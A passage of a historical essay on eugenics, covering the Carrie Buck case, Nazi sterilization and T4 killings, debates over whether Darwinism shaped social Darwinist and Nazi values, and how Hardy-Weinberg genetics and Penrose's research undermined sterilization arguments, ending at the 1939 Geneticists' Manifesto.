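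Britain chose segregation through the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which came into force in April 1914 and allowed the authorities to detain people indefinitely in institutions but not to sterilize them. The act defined the feeble-minded largely by their need for care, supervision and control, for their own protection or that of others. This definition described how someone got on in society and didn't identify any hereditary condition. The act also covered "moral imbeciles," and officials could detain women classed as defective who had an illegitimate child while receiving poor relief. At its height, institutions held about 65,000 people under the act, which remained in force until 1959.

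Keeping people in institutions was expensive, and by the 1930s many governments saw sterilization as cheaper. According to Paul, thirty American states, all the Scandinavian countries, Estonia, Turkey and Japan had passed sterilization laws by 1940.

### Carrie Buck

Courts struck down several of the early American sterilization laws. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office for Davenport, drafted a model statute that he hoped would survive court challenges, and Virginia passed a version of it in 1924. The state then chose Carrie Buck for a test case.

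Buck was eighteen and lived in the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, where her mother Emma was also an inmate. She had grown up with foster parents in Charlottesville, who took her out of school after the sixth grade to do housework. Her school record was normal, and one teacher had praised her conduct and lessons. At seventeen she became pregnant, and she later said her foster mother's nephew had raped her. The foster parents had her committed as feeble-minded and kept the baby, Vivian.

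The state had to show that Buck's supposed defect was hereditary. Without meeting her, Laughlin supplied a written opinion that described her family as part of a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class." A social worker testified that Vivian, who was about seven months old, did not look quite normal. Buck's lawyer called no witnesses. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's lawyer was a former director of the Colony and an old friend of the state's lawyer.

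In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilization law by eight votes to one. "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the Court's opinion. He reasoned that the public had more than once called on its best citizens to give their lives, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "already sap the strength of the State." He also argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes.

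None of the three generations fitted the phrase well. The Colony had given Carrie a mental age of nine, which made her a "moron" rather than an "imbecile" in the classification of the day. Vivian made the honor roll at school before she died of an infection at the age of eight. Surgeons sterilized Carrie that October, and the Colony soon released her. She married, worked for years caring for other people, and enjoyed newspapers and crossword puzzles. Doctors also sterilized her younger sister Doris, but told her they were removing her appendix. Doris spent years trying to have a child and learned the truth only in old age.

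The comparison with vaccination would be weak even if the facts had been as Holmes believed. Vaccination protects both the recipient and the neighbors from a disease that spreads in weeks. Sterilization gave Buck no such benefit and took away her chance to have another child.

By 1945 American institutions had reported more than 40,000 eugenic sterilizations, about two-fifths of them in California. The more familiar total of about 60,000 includes later operations.

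### Germany from 1933

The German law of July 1933 went much further. It covered people living at home as well as in institutions, and it listed nine conditions, among them schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness, severe alcoholism and "congenital feeble-mindedness." Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, heard the cases in private. In 1934 they ordered sterilization in 56,244 of the 64,499 cases they decided, most often for feeble-mindedness. Doctors tested for it with questions such as who Bismarck was and when Christmas falls, and could cite a disorderly life as evidence even when someone answered correctly.

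Germany had sterilized about 400,000 people by 1945, roughly ten times the American total, with half the population and in less than a third of the time. Several thousand of the 400,000, most of them women, died from the operation.

In 1939 the regime began to kill disabled people. Doctors and midwives had to report disabled infants and young children, and staff in special hospital wards killed many of them with drugs or starvation. In October Hitler signed an authorization to kill adult patients and backdated it to September 1, the day the war began. Institutions filled in a form on each patient's diagnosis, length of stay and ability to work. Medical assessors in the program, known as T4, marked each form for life or death, usually without seeing the patient. By August 1941, staff at six killing centers had murdered 70,273 people in gas chambers, by the program's own count. Hitler then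 halted the gassing of adult patients, but doctors and nurses went on killing with drugs and hunger until the end of the war. Paul puts the dead among Germany's institutionalized disabled people at up to 200,000, and estimates that include the occupied countries range from 250,000 to 300,000.

The organizers of these murders wanted hospital beds, staff and food for the war, and regarded people who could not work as "useless eaters." Heredity cannot explain the killings, because patients whom the state had sterilized or locked away were not going to have children. One of the organizers' statisticians calculated that the first 70,273 deaths would save about 142 million Reichsmarks' worth of food over ten years. Farr had valued a laborer's baby in a similar way, by subtracting the cost of its keep from its future earnings, but he had not proposed doing anything to babies whose value was negative.

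## Did evolutionary theory change values or excuse existing ones?

The statistician who added up the food saved by the T4 murders did not need a theory of evolution. Many other people in this history did appeal to evolution or heredity, and most of them seem to have meant it. Some may have restated their values because Darwin had changed their picture of the world, while others may have borrowed his vocabulary for values they had held all along. Four questions help to tell reinterpretation from rationalization:

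1. *Timing:* did the person reach the conclusion before the theory appeared?
2. *Independence:* would the person have held it without the theory?
3. *Cost:* did holding it cost the person anything, or commit them to anything unwelcome?
4. *Movement:* did the conclusion change when the science changed?

None of these questions is decisive. Someone may have held an opinion for years without acting on it until Darwin gave them a reason. Historians can usually judge whether a conclusion was independent of the theory only by looking for people who rejected the theory and still reached that conclusion. Making sacrifices for a belief is better evidence of sincerity than of good reasoning, since people sometimes suffer for beliefs they have rationalized. A person who resists a new finding may also have good scientific reasons.

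People can also reach a new conclusion by combining old values with new beliefs about the facts. A doctor who learns that tuberculosis is contagious will start to isolate patients without caring about them any less. A legislator who wanted to reduce suffering might have voted for sterilization because he believed the suffering was hereditary. He was wrong about heredity, but his values had not changed, and he was not necessarily making excuses.

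### Spencer, Sumner and American businessmen

Herbert Spencer published his best-known attack on the poor laws eight years before the *Origin*, so his politics clearly came first. Much of his argument did depend on Lamarckian inheritance, the idea that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. Many people thought the German biologist August Weismann had refuted this idea in the late 1880s, when he cut off the tails of several generations of mice and found that their young still grew normal ones. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) describes how Spencer became a leading defender of the old view. He had a case, because Lamarckian inheritance was supposed to pass on changes caused by an animal's own efforts or habits, and the mice had not lost their tails that way. But even if he had accepted Weismann's conclusion, he would have had little reason to change his mind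 about the poor laws, because they violated his principle of equal freedom whatever the biology.

William Graham Sumner also formed his economic opinions early. He recalled that he took his ideas about capital, labor and trade from Harriet Martineau's stories about political economy, which he had read as a boy in the 1850s. His later appeals to evolution did him more harm than good. The historian Robert Bannister, in his 1988 preface to *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth*, recounts that Sumner's remarks about the "survival of the unfittest" drew criticism even from the Nation, a magazine that sometimes sided with him. Sumner also almost lost his job in a fight with Yale's president over his use of a textbook by Spencer. By the mid-1880s he had stopped making the remarks and using the textbook, but he still held the same political views.

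Sumner also opposed the tariffs that protected American industrialists from foreign competition, and he condemned the Spanish-American War. This suggests that he sincerely believed in limited government and was not simply defending the rich, but it is not evidence that he got the belief from Darwin.

Richard Hofstadter thought that successful businessmen had adopted Darwin's terms almost by instinct. The historian Irvin Wyllie disputed this in 1959, and Leonard cites his work as evidence that businessmen who did so were extremely rare. Businessmen defending their wealth more often appealed to religion, the common good, the American republican tradition or stories of poor boys who rise through hard work. These arguments were safer in public because many Americans found Darwin's theory alarming.

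Andrew Carnegie was an exception. He wrote in his autobiography that after reading Darwin and Spencer he got rid of theology, and "light came as in a flood." But he was already a successful businessman by then, and he did not use evolution only to justify keeping his money. In the same essay that praised competition, he argued that the rich should give away their fortunes while alive, and that the state should tax large estates heavily at death.

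Bannister's conclusion that Darwinian defenses of free markets were rare depends partly on his definition. He counted people as Social Darwinists only if they invoked Darwin's authority or used phrases such as "natural selection" when discussing social policy. A colleague complained that his definition excluded everyone. Hofstadter, who commented on an early draft, told him that intellectual history "proceeds by more gross distinctions than you are aware of."

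This is a reasonable objection, because a mill owner who thought the poor deserved to fail might never have written it down, let alone cited the *Origin*. Bannister answered that nobody can prove a negative. He had checked the examples earlier historians cited and searched British and American periodicals from the 1870s through the 1910s. His finding is therefore strong evidence about what people published but weak evidence about what they said in private. He also made an exception for race, because a few American writers had happily predicted that natural selection would eliminate Black people.

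### Progressive reformers and the minimum wage

Bannister found that Darwinian language was much more common among people who wanted the state to do more. In the United States, many of them belonged to the progressive movement of about 1890 to 1920, which campaigned for safer workplaces, shorter hours and minimum wages. Leonard shows that several leading progressive economists also used theories of heredity to decide whom these reforms should help.

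Royal Meeker, later the US Commissioner of Labor, considered two ways of helping badly paid workers. If a man's work was worth $1.50 a day and he needed $2 to live, the government could pay him the missing 50 cents, or it could make $2 the legal minimum wage, in which case his employer would probably dismiss him. Meeker preferred the minimum wage, even if it put such people out of work. He thought it better for the state to support them completely and prevent them from multiplying than to subsidize them and let them have more children like themselves.

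Henry Seager, an economist at Columbia University, wrote in 1913 that a minimum wage would extend the definition of "defectives" to everyone who could not support themselves even after special training. He recommended isolation or sterilization to cut off "lines of heredity that have been proved to be undesirable."

Most progressives already held other commitments when they came to eugenics. Leonard argues in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that they believed in using statistics to find the causes of social problems, in society's right to control its members for the common good, and in government by experts. The same beliefs led them to support labor laws, so the desire for expert control did not come from biology.

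But the biology did make a difference. An economist who blamed low productivity on poor food and schooling could have supported a minimum wage, but would have had no reason to sterilize anyone. Seager's belief about heredity turned a plan to help workers into a plan to prevent some of them from having children. He could have had the same aim, a population of capable and independent people, without that belief. Adopting it also required no sacrifice from him, because other people would be sterilized.

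Leonard's examples do not show that every reformer agreed. The sociologist Lester Ward, a strong supporter of social planning, spoke in favor of selective breeding in 1891 but later criticized eugenics. He also rejected laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets alone, but denied that its defenders got it from Darwin. In 1907 he wrote that he had never seen anyone appeal to a distinctively Darwinian principle in discussions of "social Darwinism."

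### The history of the label

Later writers did much to create the popular picture of capitalists quoting Darwin. For *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals* (2004), Geoffrey Hodgson searched the journal database JSTOR in 2002 for the term "Social Darwinism". He found only nine articles or reviews that used it up to 1914, compared with 2,458 citations of Darwin and 2,786 of Spencer. He found only 21 uses before 1930.

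Hodgson repeated the search in 2023, when the database was several times larger and included many more works in languages other than English. He found 126 items up to 1939, only 37 percent of them in English. Almost all the authors were criticizing something, usually militarism, nationalism or conflict between races. As far as Hodgson could find, nobody described Sumner as a Social Darwinist before 1933 or Spencer before 1937.

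Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) made the label "social Darwinism" common and attached it firmly to free markets, partly by giving Spencer and Sumner an early chapter each. Leonard counted 4,258 uses from 1944 to May 2007, and about a third of the articles and reviews he found also mentioned Spencer, Sumner or both. The number of journals grew too, but by Hodgson's figures so did the share of articles using the label.

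Hofstadter had belonged briefly to the Communist Party in the late 1930s and told friends that he hated capitalism. Hodgson thinks that the Great Depression and sympathy for the Soviet Union encouraged scholars to use the label "social Darwinism" against defenders of free markets. Hodgson also has a stake in the argument, since he wants social scientists to use Darwinian ideas and believes that the label frightens them away. Hofstadter was less one-sided than many of his readers. He also described "Darwinist collectivism," which included reformers' support for eugenics, racism and empire, but that term never caught on.

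How often a word was used does not show how many people held the belief it describes. The word "sexism" dates from the 1960s, but men discriminated against women long before then. Hodgson accepts that individualist, racist and imperialist ideas were real, even if "Social Darwinism" was the wrong name for them.

The political theorist Mike Hawkins argued in *Social Darwinism in European and American Thought, 1860–1945* (1997) that people could share a world view without having a name for it. He defined this world view by five beliefs: biological laws govern human beings as they do other organisms; population growth creates a struggle for resources; inherited traits that help in the struggle spread; over time, this process produces new species and eliminates others; and the same process explains much of human culture. Because the five beliefs do not include a political program, Hawkins could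 count both Spencer and Hitler as Social Darwinists.

Hodgson replied that historians who choose a set of beliefs and then look for people who held them will always find some, and cannot answer a rival who starts with a different set. He also accused Hawkins of applying the definition unevenly. Kropotkin seems to meet it, since he thought that natural selection favored mutual aid, but Hawkins was reluctant to include him.

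Hodgson's objection to the method is too sweeping, because historians often need categories that people in the past did not use. The objection about Kropotkin is better, and it also points to a limit on what Hawkins's definition can explain. If Spencer, Kropotkin and Hitler could all share the world view, then we can know that someone held it without knowing what else that person valued, or whether Darwin had anything to do with it.

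### Galton's loss of faith

Francis Galton is a much stronger candidate for genuine reinterpretation. In 1869 he wrote to Darwin that the old arguments from design had made him wretched, because he felt they were worthless but could not prove it. He said the *Origin* had caused "a real crisis in my life" and driven away his superstition as if it had been a nightmare. This resembled an ontological crisis, except that Galton experienced it mainly as a relief.

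Galton then gave some old religious ideas a biological meaning. In *Hereditary Genius* he proposed that the sense of original sin showed that moral culture was rising faster than people's inherited nature could follow, not that humanity had fallen from a higher state. In 1904 he said that eugenics must enter the national conscience "like a new religion." The former ancestor-worshipper in Demski's example could similarly keep the old formula but take it in a looser sense.

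Galton's earlier views complicate this account. He wrote in his memoirs that Darwin's views encouraged him to pursue questions about heredity and the improvement of the human race that had "long interested" him. He was also willing to rank peoples by intelligence before On the Origin of Species appeared in 1859. In an 1853 book about his travels in southern Africa, he compared a local man's attempts to count with his dog's efforts to keep track of her puppies, and thought the comparison favoured the dog.

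Losing his religion did not determine what he would value instead, either. Darwin also stopped believing in Christianity, yet he insisted on helping the weak and distrusted every practical scheme for controlling human breeding.

Galton gave up little by adopting his new beliefs. He was rich, and as a grandson of Erasmus Darwin he belonged to the kind of family that was superior according to his theory. The theory was awkward for him in one respect, since he and his wife had no children and so, by his own standard, had failed to pass on their gifts.

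Galton did follow the evidence about how heredity works. He reasoned that if the hereditary particles Darwin had proposed traveled in the blood, transfusing rabbits with blood from another breed should affect the color of their young. He found no such effect and published the result in 1871, although Darwin objected that he had never said the particles were in the blood. But Galton's eugenic program did not depend on the mechanism of heredity, so the result gave him no reason to revise it.

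Darwin's theory most likely removed Galton's religious reasons for resisting an idea that already attracted him. If so, it affected what Galton valued, but by building on preferences he already had.

### Did Hitler get his ideas from Darwin?

The historian Richard Weikart has argued in two books that Darwinism was an important influence on Hitler's ideology. Robert Richards denies this in the title essay of *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* (2013). They disagree about whether Hitler believed in evolution and whether such a belief had much to do with his crimes.

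Richards, a historian of science at the University of Chicago, relies heavily on a January 1942 conversation in which Hitler asked what right people had to believe that humans had not always been as they are now. He also cites Hitler's statement in *Mein Kampf* that the fox is always a fox and the goose always a goose. He takes this to mean that Hitler believed in fixed types, which no Darwinian could accept.

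In *Was Hitler Influenced by Darwinism?*, Weikart replies that the passage about foxes and geese warns against interbreeding and does not deny that species change over long periods. He also quotes a 1927 speech in which Hitler told pacifists that they would still be animals if their ancestors had not fought. In another remark he quotes, from February 1942, only a month after the doubts that Richards cites, Hitler said that men who shave are continuing an evolution in which humans have been losing their hair for millions of years. Weikart adds that the official school curriculum of 1938 required biology teachers to cover Darwinism and human origins.

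Weikart is more convincing on this point. The wartime remarks come from other people's notes of Hitler's conversation, so their exact wording is uncertain, but the same is true of the remark Richards relies on. Hitler seems to have accepted human evolution most of the time, so it is too strong to say that he did not believe in it.

Richards has the better case on what caused Hitler's racism. The French aristocrat Arthur de Gobineau published his theory that racial mixing destroys civilizations in the 1850s, mostly before the *Origin* was written. Houston Stewart Chamberlain, a British-born writer whom Hitler admired and visited, took up the theme in 1899. Chamberlain rejected evolution altogether but still described a life-and-death struggle between Aryans and Jews. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler credited two Viennese politicians, Karl Lueger and Georg von Schönerer, with changing his mind about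 the Jews. The book is self-serving, but Hitler had no obvious reason to hide a famous scientist's influence.

Weikart agrees that Gobineau owed nothing to Darwin, and lists nationalism, Christian antisemitism and the First World War among Hitler's other influences. A 2006 review of his book *From Darwin to Hitler* summarizes its thesis as being that Darwinism was "a necessary, but not sufficient, cause" of Nazi ideology. Chamberlain is evidence against the claim that it was necessary, because he arrived at the idea of racial struggle without relying on evolution. Weikart points out that several German racial theorists combined Gobineau with Darwin and saw no contradiction. This is good evidence that Darwinism influenced the form of Nazi racism, but not that the racism would have been absent without Darwinism.

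The two historians disagree less about the label "social Darwinian" than their books suggest. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Richards acknowledged that it applied to Hitler in its usual sense. He was replying to Yvonne Sherratt, who had argued in her review there that the Nazis could adopt ideas such as the survival of the fittest without a coherent theory of evolution.

Darwin's writings offered one kind of excuse. Weikart's *Response to Sander Gliboff's Review on H-German* quotes his prediction in *The Descent of Man* that the "civilised races" would almost certainly exterminate and replace the "savage races" within a few centuries. Although this is a forecast and not a recommendation, people who think killing is inevitable may find it easier to take part in it or do nothing to stop it.

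The best evidence for a real change of values concerns scientists and doctors, not Hitler. In *General Response to Critics*, Weikart stresses that many leading Darwinists openly argued that evolutionary theory undermined the sanctity of human life, and appealed to the theory when they promoted infanticide and euthanasia. Ernst Haeckel, for instance, proposed in 1904 that a commission of doctors be allowed to approve a quick and painless death for incurable patients. People who argued this way gave up a value because they thought it no longer had a basis.

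Even so, others reached similar conclusions without relying mainly on evolutionary theory. In 1920 the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued, mainly on the basis of law and the cost of care, that doctors should be allowed to kill some severely disabled patients. Darwin and many others who were convinced of his theory never proposed such a policy.

The Discovery Institute, which promotes the view that an intelligent designer shaped living things, helped fund *From Darwin to Hitler*. That is no reason to doubt Weikart's quotations. The dispute also has no bearing on whether evolution is true, which, as Richards points out, would not change even if Hitler had read the *Origin* every night.

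### The results and the gaps

| Person | Conclusion | Held before the theory? | Likely without it? | Cost to the holder | Changed with the science? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | No tax-funded poor relief | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Sumner | Free markets | Yes | Yes | High | No |
| Seager | Sterilization or isolation of people with "undesirable" heredity | Born too late to tell | Unlikely | None known | Unknown |
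| Galton | Selective marriage | Partly | Uncertain | Small | On the mechanism of heredity, but not on policy |
| Hitler | Racial struggle and persecution of Jews | Born too late, but the ideas were older | Probably | None known | No sign of it |

Claims about what people would have believed without the theory are judgements, not findings. The timing test works well only for people who were old enough to have opinions before 1859. The movement test is weaker than it looks because Spencer, Sumner and Galton had all died by 1911, so they could not respond to most of the genetic research that counted against eugenics.

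Nearly all the evidence comes from people who wrote books, articles or speeches. Historians know much less about the institution doctors and local officials who selected patients for sterilization, because few of them recorded why they thought it was right.

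## What population genetics and heredity research did to eugenic claims

Many geneticists after Francis Galton supported eugenics, and some of them did the research that counted against it. The conclusions they drew from it are therefore better evidence than Galton's career of whether new science changes people's minds. By the late 1930s, they had good reason to believe that selection removes a rare recessive gene very slowly and that "feeble-mindedness" was not a single inherited condition.

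### Dominant and recessive genes

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the copies can differ. A version of a gene is dominant if one copy is enough to produce a trait, and recessive if two are needed.

The American geneticist T. H. Morgan (1925), in *Evolution and Genetics*, gave a kind of short-fingeredness as an example of a dominant trait. If a man with one copy of the gene marries a woman without it, about half of their children have short fingers. The rest do not have the gene and cannot pass it on. Albinism is recessive, so someone with a single copy of the gene, called a carrier, has normal coloring. When two carriers have a child, the child has a one in four chance of getting the gene from both of them and being an albino.

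If everyone with short fingers had no children, the trait would disappear in one generation, apart from new mutations, but if everyone with albinism did the same, carriers would still have albino children.

In 1908 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg independently worked out how many carriers to expect. Let *q* be the recessive version's share of all the copies of a gene in a population, and let *p* = 1 − *q* be the share of the other version. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child has a probability *q* of getting the recessive version from its mother and the same probability of getting it from its father. The population then consists of

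- *p*² people with no recessive copy,
- 2*pq* carriers, and
- *q*² people with two recessive copies, who have the trait.

According to *Century of Hardy–Weinberg Equilibrium*, these proportions appear after one generation of random mating in an indefinitely large population without mutation or selection.

Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a recessive condition. Then *q*² is 0.01 and *q* is 0.1. A town of 10,000 people has 100 with the condition, 1,800 carriers and 8,100 with no recessive copy. The affected people have 200 copies of the recessive gene and the carriers have 1,800, so sterilizing every affected person would leave nine-tenths of the copies in place.

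### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose now that nobody with the condition has children. All the parents of the next generation are either carriers or people with no recessive copy, and half of the carriers' copies are recessive. The new gene frequency is

*q*₁ = *pq* / (*p*² + 2*pq*) = *q*₀ / (1 + *q*₀)

This is easier to use upside down, because 1/*q*₁ = 1/*q*₀ + 1. Each generation of selection adds exactly 1 to the reciprocal of the gene frequency. After *n* generations,

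*qₙ* = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* *q*₀)

In the town, 1/*q* starts at 10. For the condition to fall to 1 person in 1,000, *q* must fall to about 0.0316, which raises 1/*q* to 31.6 and takes about 22 generations. Reaching 1 in 10,000, where 1/*q* is 100, takes another 68 generations, and reaching 1 in 100,000 takes 216 more. At 30 years to a generation, the whole program would last about 9,200 years.

| People with the condition | Carriers | Fall in the next generation | Generations until it is a tenth as common |
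|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 17.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.1% | 6.0% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 216 |

Selection slows because carriers hold a growing share of the remaining copies of the gene. When 1 person in 100 has the condition, there are 18 carriers for each affected person, and when 1 in 10,000 has it, there are 198.

### Punnett's 8,000 years

Many early eugenicists expected much faster results. In 1912 Charles Davenport predicted that one generation of segregation would reduce the "crop of defectives" to practically nothing, according to an essay by Paul on the decline of eugenics. The Harvard geneticist Edward East pointed out in 1917 that hidden carriers made this impossible. The same year the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett consulted Hardy and calculated how long such a reduction would take.

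Punnett accepted East's estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feeble-minded, and assumed that a single recessive gene was the cause. Aylward and colleagues quote his conclusion that reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years." The formula gives 298 generations, or about 9,500 years at the roughly 32 years per generation that his figures imply. Punnett therefore underestimated the time, but both results support his point that the reduction would be very slow.

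Punnett still supported eugenics, and he concluded that eugenicists needed a way to identify carriers so that society could restrict their reproduction too. He and East hoped this was possible because they suspected that the gene was not completely recessive and that carriers might show some sign of it. But by Punnett's figures, about 10 percent of the population were carriers, so his solution would have applied to roughly 35 times as many people as the original policy.

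Carriers would also have been common in respectable families. Barker (1989), in *The Biology of Stupidity*, applied the recessive theory to Henry Goddard's Kallikak family, whose "bad" line supposedly began with a soldier and a feeble-minded girl. For their son to be feeble-minded, the soldier had to be a carrier. Each of his seven legitimate children then had an even chance of inheriting the gene, so the chance that none inherited it was 1 in 128. If Goddard was right about the gene, the "good" line had probably been passing it on for more than a century.

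### Fisher's 17 percent

Opponents of sterilization were delighted with Punnett's calculation. The Central Association for Mental Welfare used it in pamphlets, and speakers cited it at a 1923 meeting of the British Medical Association (Aylward and McGuire, 2025, *Defective data*). Leaders of the Eugenics Society encouraged the statistician R. A. Fisher to answer it, which he did in 1924.

Fisher used the same mathematics but asked how much a policy would achieve in one generation. If 1 person in 100 has the condition, preventing all of them from having children lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.0909. In a town of 10,000, the number affected falls from 100 to about 83, or by 17.4 percent. After three generations it has fallen by over 40 percent. Fisher thought this would greatly reduce public spending and personal misery, and it did not matter to him that eliminating the last few cases would take thousands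 of years.

Punnett and Fisher both calculated correctly, but Fisher's result depends heavily on how common the condition is at the start. At 3 in 1,000, the frequency Punnett used to calculate his figure of 8,000 years, the condition's frequency falls by only 10 percent in one generation and 26 percent in three.

Fisher also objected that Punnett had assumed random mating. He argued that people mostly marry within their social class and that the feeble-minded sink to the lowest one, so they often have children with one another or with carriers. This concentrates the gene among people the policy would reach. Suppose all 100 affected people in the town belong to a district of 1,000 who marry only one another, and nobody elsewhere has the gene. Within the district *q* is then 0.316, and one generation of selection reduces the number affected from 100 to 58, a fall of 42 percent instead of the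 17 percent under random mating.

The reasoning is valid, but the evidence for concentration was ambiguous. If poor food, disease and bad schools caused people to do badly in life, officials would still find most of the "feeble-minded" in the poorest class. Fisher took his data on this point from Goddard, whose field workers had often judged people by reputation.

### Tredgold's 5 percent

The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked him for another pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand," with a formula or two to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. Fisher never wrote it. In July 1930 Mallet still called the 17 percent figure one of the Society's chief weapons.

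Doctors who worked in institutions did not believe Fisher's figure. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, reported in The Lancet that very few of the parents of 2,500 inmates were certifiable as defective. Most were decent people who supported themselves, and no sterilization law would apply to them. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who chaired the Central Association's medical committee, called Fisher's figure an "absurdity." He estimated from long experience that only about one certified person in twenty had a parent who was also certified. He concluded that sterilizing everyone with a certificate could prevent at most 5 percent of cases in a generation, and that a voluntary scheme would prevent fewer.

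The Hardy-Weinberg proportions show how much Fisher and Tredgold disagreed. If a recessive condition affects 1 person in 100, and affected people have as many children as anyone else, then 19 percent of affected people should have at least one affected parent. Tredgold's estimate was 5 percent. Perhaps the feeble-minded had fewer children than other people, in which case sterilizing them would prevent fewer births. Perhaps many feeble-minded parents were not certified, in which case the law would not apply to them. Or perhaps the theory of a single recessive gene was wrong. In each case, Fisher's calculation was a poor guide to the law's effects.

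Tredgold's number was only an estimate, and it does not show that the policy was useless. A 1926 letter to The Spectator, printed under the title *A Racial Danger*, had already argued that there could still be a benefit worth striving for even if few defectives had a feeble-minded parent. The writer then made a different argument for the same policy by appealing to the importance of the home environment, since a child can suffer from a parent's incapacity without inheriting it.

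Carlos Blacker, the Society's general secretary, had to defend the 17 percent figure to medical organizations. He was dismayed to learn that Fisher had meant it only as an academic correction to Punnett and would not say what result to expect in practice. Blacker persuaded his colleagues to leave the figure out of the next edition of their main pamphlet. Aylward and McGuire find it ironic that the association that attacked Fisher's number had itself promoted Punnett's, which came from the same calculation. The Society kept its sterilization proposal and took a bill to Parliament in 1931, where it failed.

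### Was feeble-mindedness one thing?

All these calculations rested on the assumption that there was a gene to select against. W. F. R. Weldon, an English zoologist who died in 1906, had distrusted this kind of reasoning from the beginning. He pointed out that the peas Mendelians sorted into yellow and green came in many intermediate shades. Aylward and colleagues explain that Weldon thought visible traits resulted from complex interactions between heredity and environment during development. His former colleagues went on teaching this view at Oxford, where the future geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley studied.

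The biologist Lancelot Hogben made the best-known version of the argument in *Nature and Nurture* (1933). He discussed experiments on two strains of fruit flies whose eyes had unusually few facets. The difference in facet number between the strains depended on the temperature at which the flies developed. Heredity and temperature both mattered, but nobody could say how much of the difference was due to heredity without specifying the temperature.

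Haldane taught that a change of environment could even reverse a difference. One variety of wheat may yield more than another in wet soil and less in dry soil, so it makes no sense to call either variety better without specifying the soil. Similarly, a eugenicist who compared children from a slum with children from a comfortable suburb could not tell how either group would have done in the other's environment.

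Morgan had spent years studying heredity in fruit flies and did not doubt that humans also inherit many traits by Mendel's rules, so his criticism of the claims about feeble-mindedness was especially damaging. He wrote that it was "extravagant" to attribute the condition to a single Mendelian factor when nobody had defined where it began and ended. He added that it might have several physical causes and that nobody knew how many cases were due to syphilis.

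Morgan also thought that pedigrees full of crime, alcoholism and disease proved very little, because the families had lived in conditions that might have ruined an average family. The effects might be "communicated rather than inherited." Pellagra is an example. In 1916 Davenport published pedigrees to show that it was inherited (Allen 2011, *Eugenics and Modern Biology*), but the disease is caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin and ran in families because their members ate the same food.

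Morgan recommended more research into social causes and suggested that social reforms might solve part of the problem sooner. But he did not oppose every eugenic aim. He believed that people probably differed genetically in mental ability, and supposed that eliminating a few extreme disorders might improve the human average. He denied, however, that anyone knew enough to carry out the larger programs.

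A similar criticism applied to intelligence tests. In 1923 the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham analyzed the US Army's wartime tests and found that recent immigrants scored lower than those who had been in the country longer. He inferred that the quality of immigrants was declining. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the scores were more closely related to years of schooling. The evidence later persuaded Brigham that such comparisons were unsound, and in 1930 he wrote that his own study had been "without foundation." By then Congress had already restricted immigration.

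### Penrose and the Colchester Survey

Lionel Penrose, a doctor and geneticist, went to work at an institution in Colchester, England, in 1931. He studied each patient individually, looking for physical and medical causes of their disabilities, and investigated their families. His 1938 report on 1,280 cases is known as the Colchester Survey. Colleagues recalled that Penrose played with his patients and listened to them kindly, which was unusual in a field that relied on hearsay and statistics.

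Penrose found that "mental defect" covered many conditions with different causes, some mainly genetic, some mainly environmental and many a mixture of both. Down syndrome, for example, is more common among the children of older mothers. This variety of causes could also explain the exceptions David Heron had found to the recessive theory, since two parents whose disabilities have different causes, even if both causes are recessive, can have unaffected children.

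The survey covered people in one institution, so it could not show how common each cause was nationwide. It was still strong evidence against the single-gene theory, because that theory allowed only one cause.

Penrose later examined a condition for which the recessive theory was correct. People with phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in protein, and without treatment nearly all of them develop severe intellectual disabilities. In *Phenylketonuria*, his first lecture as professor of eugenics in London, Penrose (1946) reported that the parents were almost always unaffected. Of the 56 pairs of parents in his records, five were first cousins, compared with less than 1 percent of all married couples. A rare recessive gene would produce this pattern, because cousins share grandparents and are therefore more likely than unrelated people to carry the same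 gene.

About 1 person in 50,000 in Britain had the condition. The square root of this gives a gene frequency of about 1 in 223, so roughly 1 person in 112 was a carrier. Sterilizing the affected people would have been almost pointless, because hardly any of them had children. Removing the gene would have meant also sterilizing the carriers, about 1 percent of the normal population, if anyone could have found them. Penrose said that "only a lunatic would advocate such a procedure" to prevent a handful of harmless cases.

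He added that about two people in three probably carried at least one serious recessive defect. If so, eugenicists could not divide humanity into a sound majority and a tainted minority, and most members of the Eugenics Society would themselves have been carriers.

Penrose also insisted that a hereditary condition can be treatable. He did not expect anything like a cure for phenylketonuria, but in the 1950s doctors found that a diet low in phenylalanine could prevent most of the damage if a child started it early enough. On this diet, a child with two copies of the gene can now grow up with normal intelligence, even though the genes are unchanged.

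These findings weakened the case for sterilization. Fisher's calculation depended on a recessive condition that affected about 1 person in 100. Feeble-mindedness may have been that common by the definitions of the day, but it was not a single recessive condition. Phenylketonuria was recessive but so rare that, by the same calculation, sterilization would have had a negligible effect.

A eugenicist could still argue that many genes with small effects contribute to intelligence, and that selection could change the average without eliminating any particular gene. Animal breeders do this with traits such as milk yield. *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, a 1948 article in the Eugenics Review, described this kind of inheritance as far more important for practical eugenics than single genes. Penrose answered that a slight improvement in the environment within one generation could easily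 outweigh any genetic effect of differences in family size.

### The Geneticists' Manifesto

In 1939, twenty-three leading geneticists signed a statement, later known as the Geneticists' Manifesto, in connection with the International Congress of Genetics in Edinburgh. The signatories included Haldane, Hogben and the American Hermann Muller. The statement opened with the question of how the world's population could most effectively be improved genetically.

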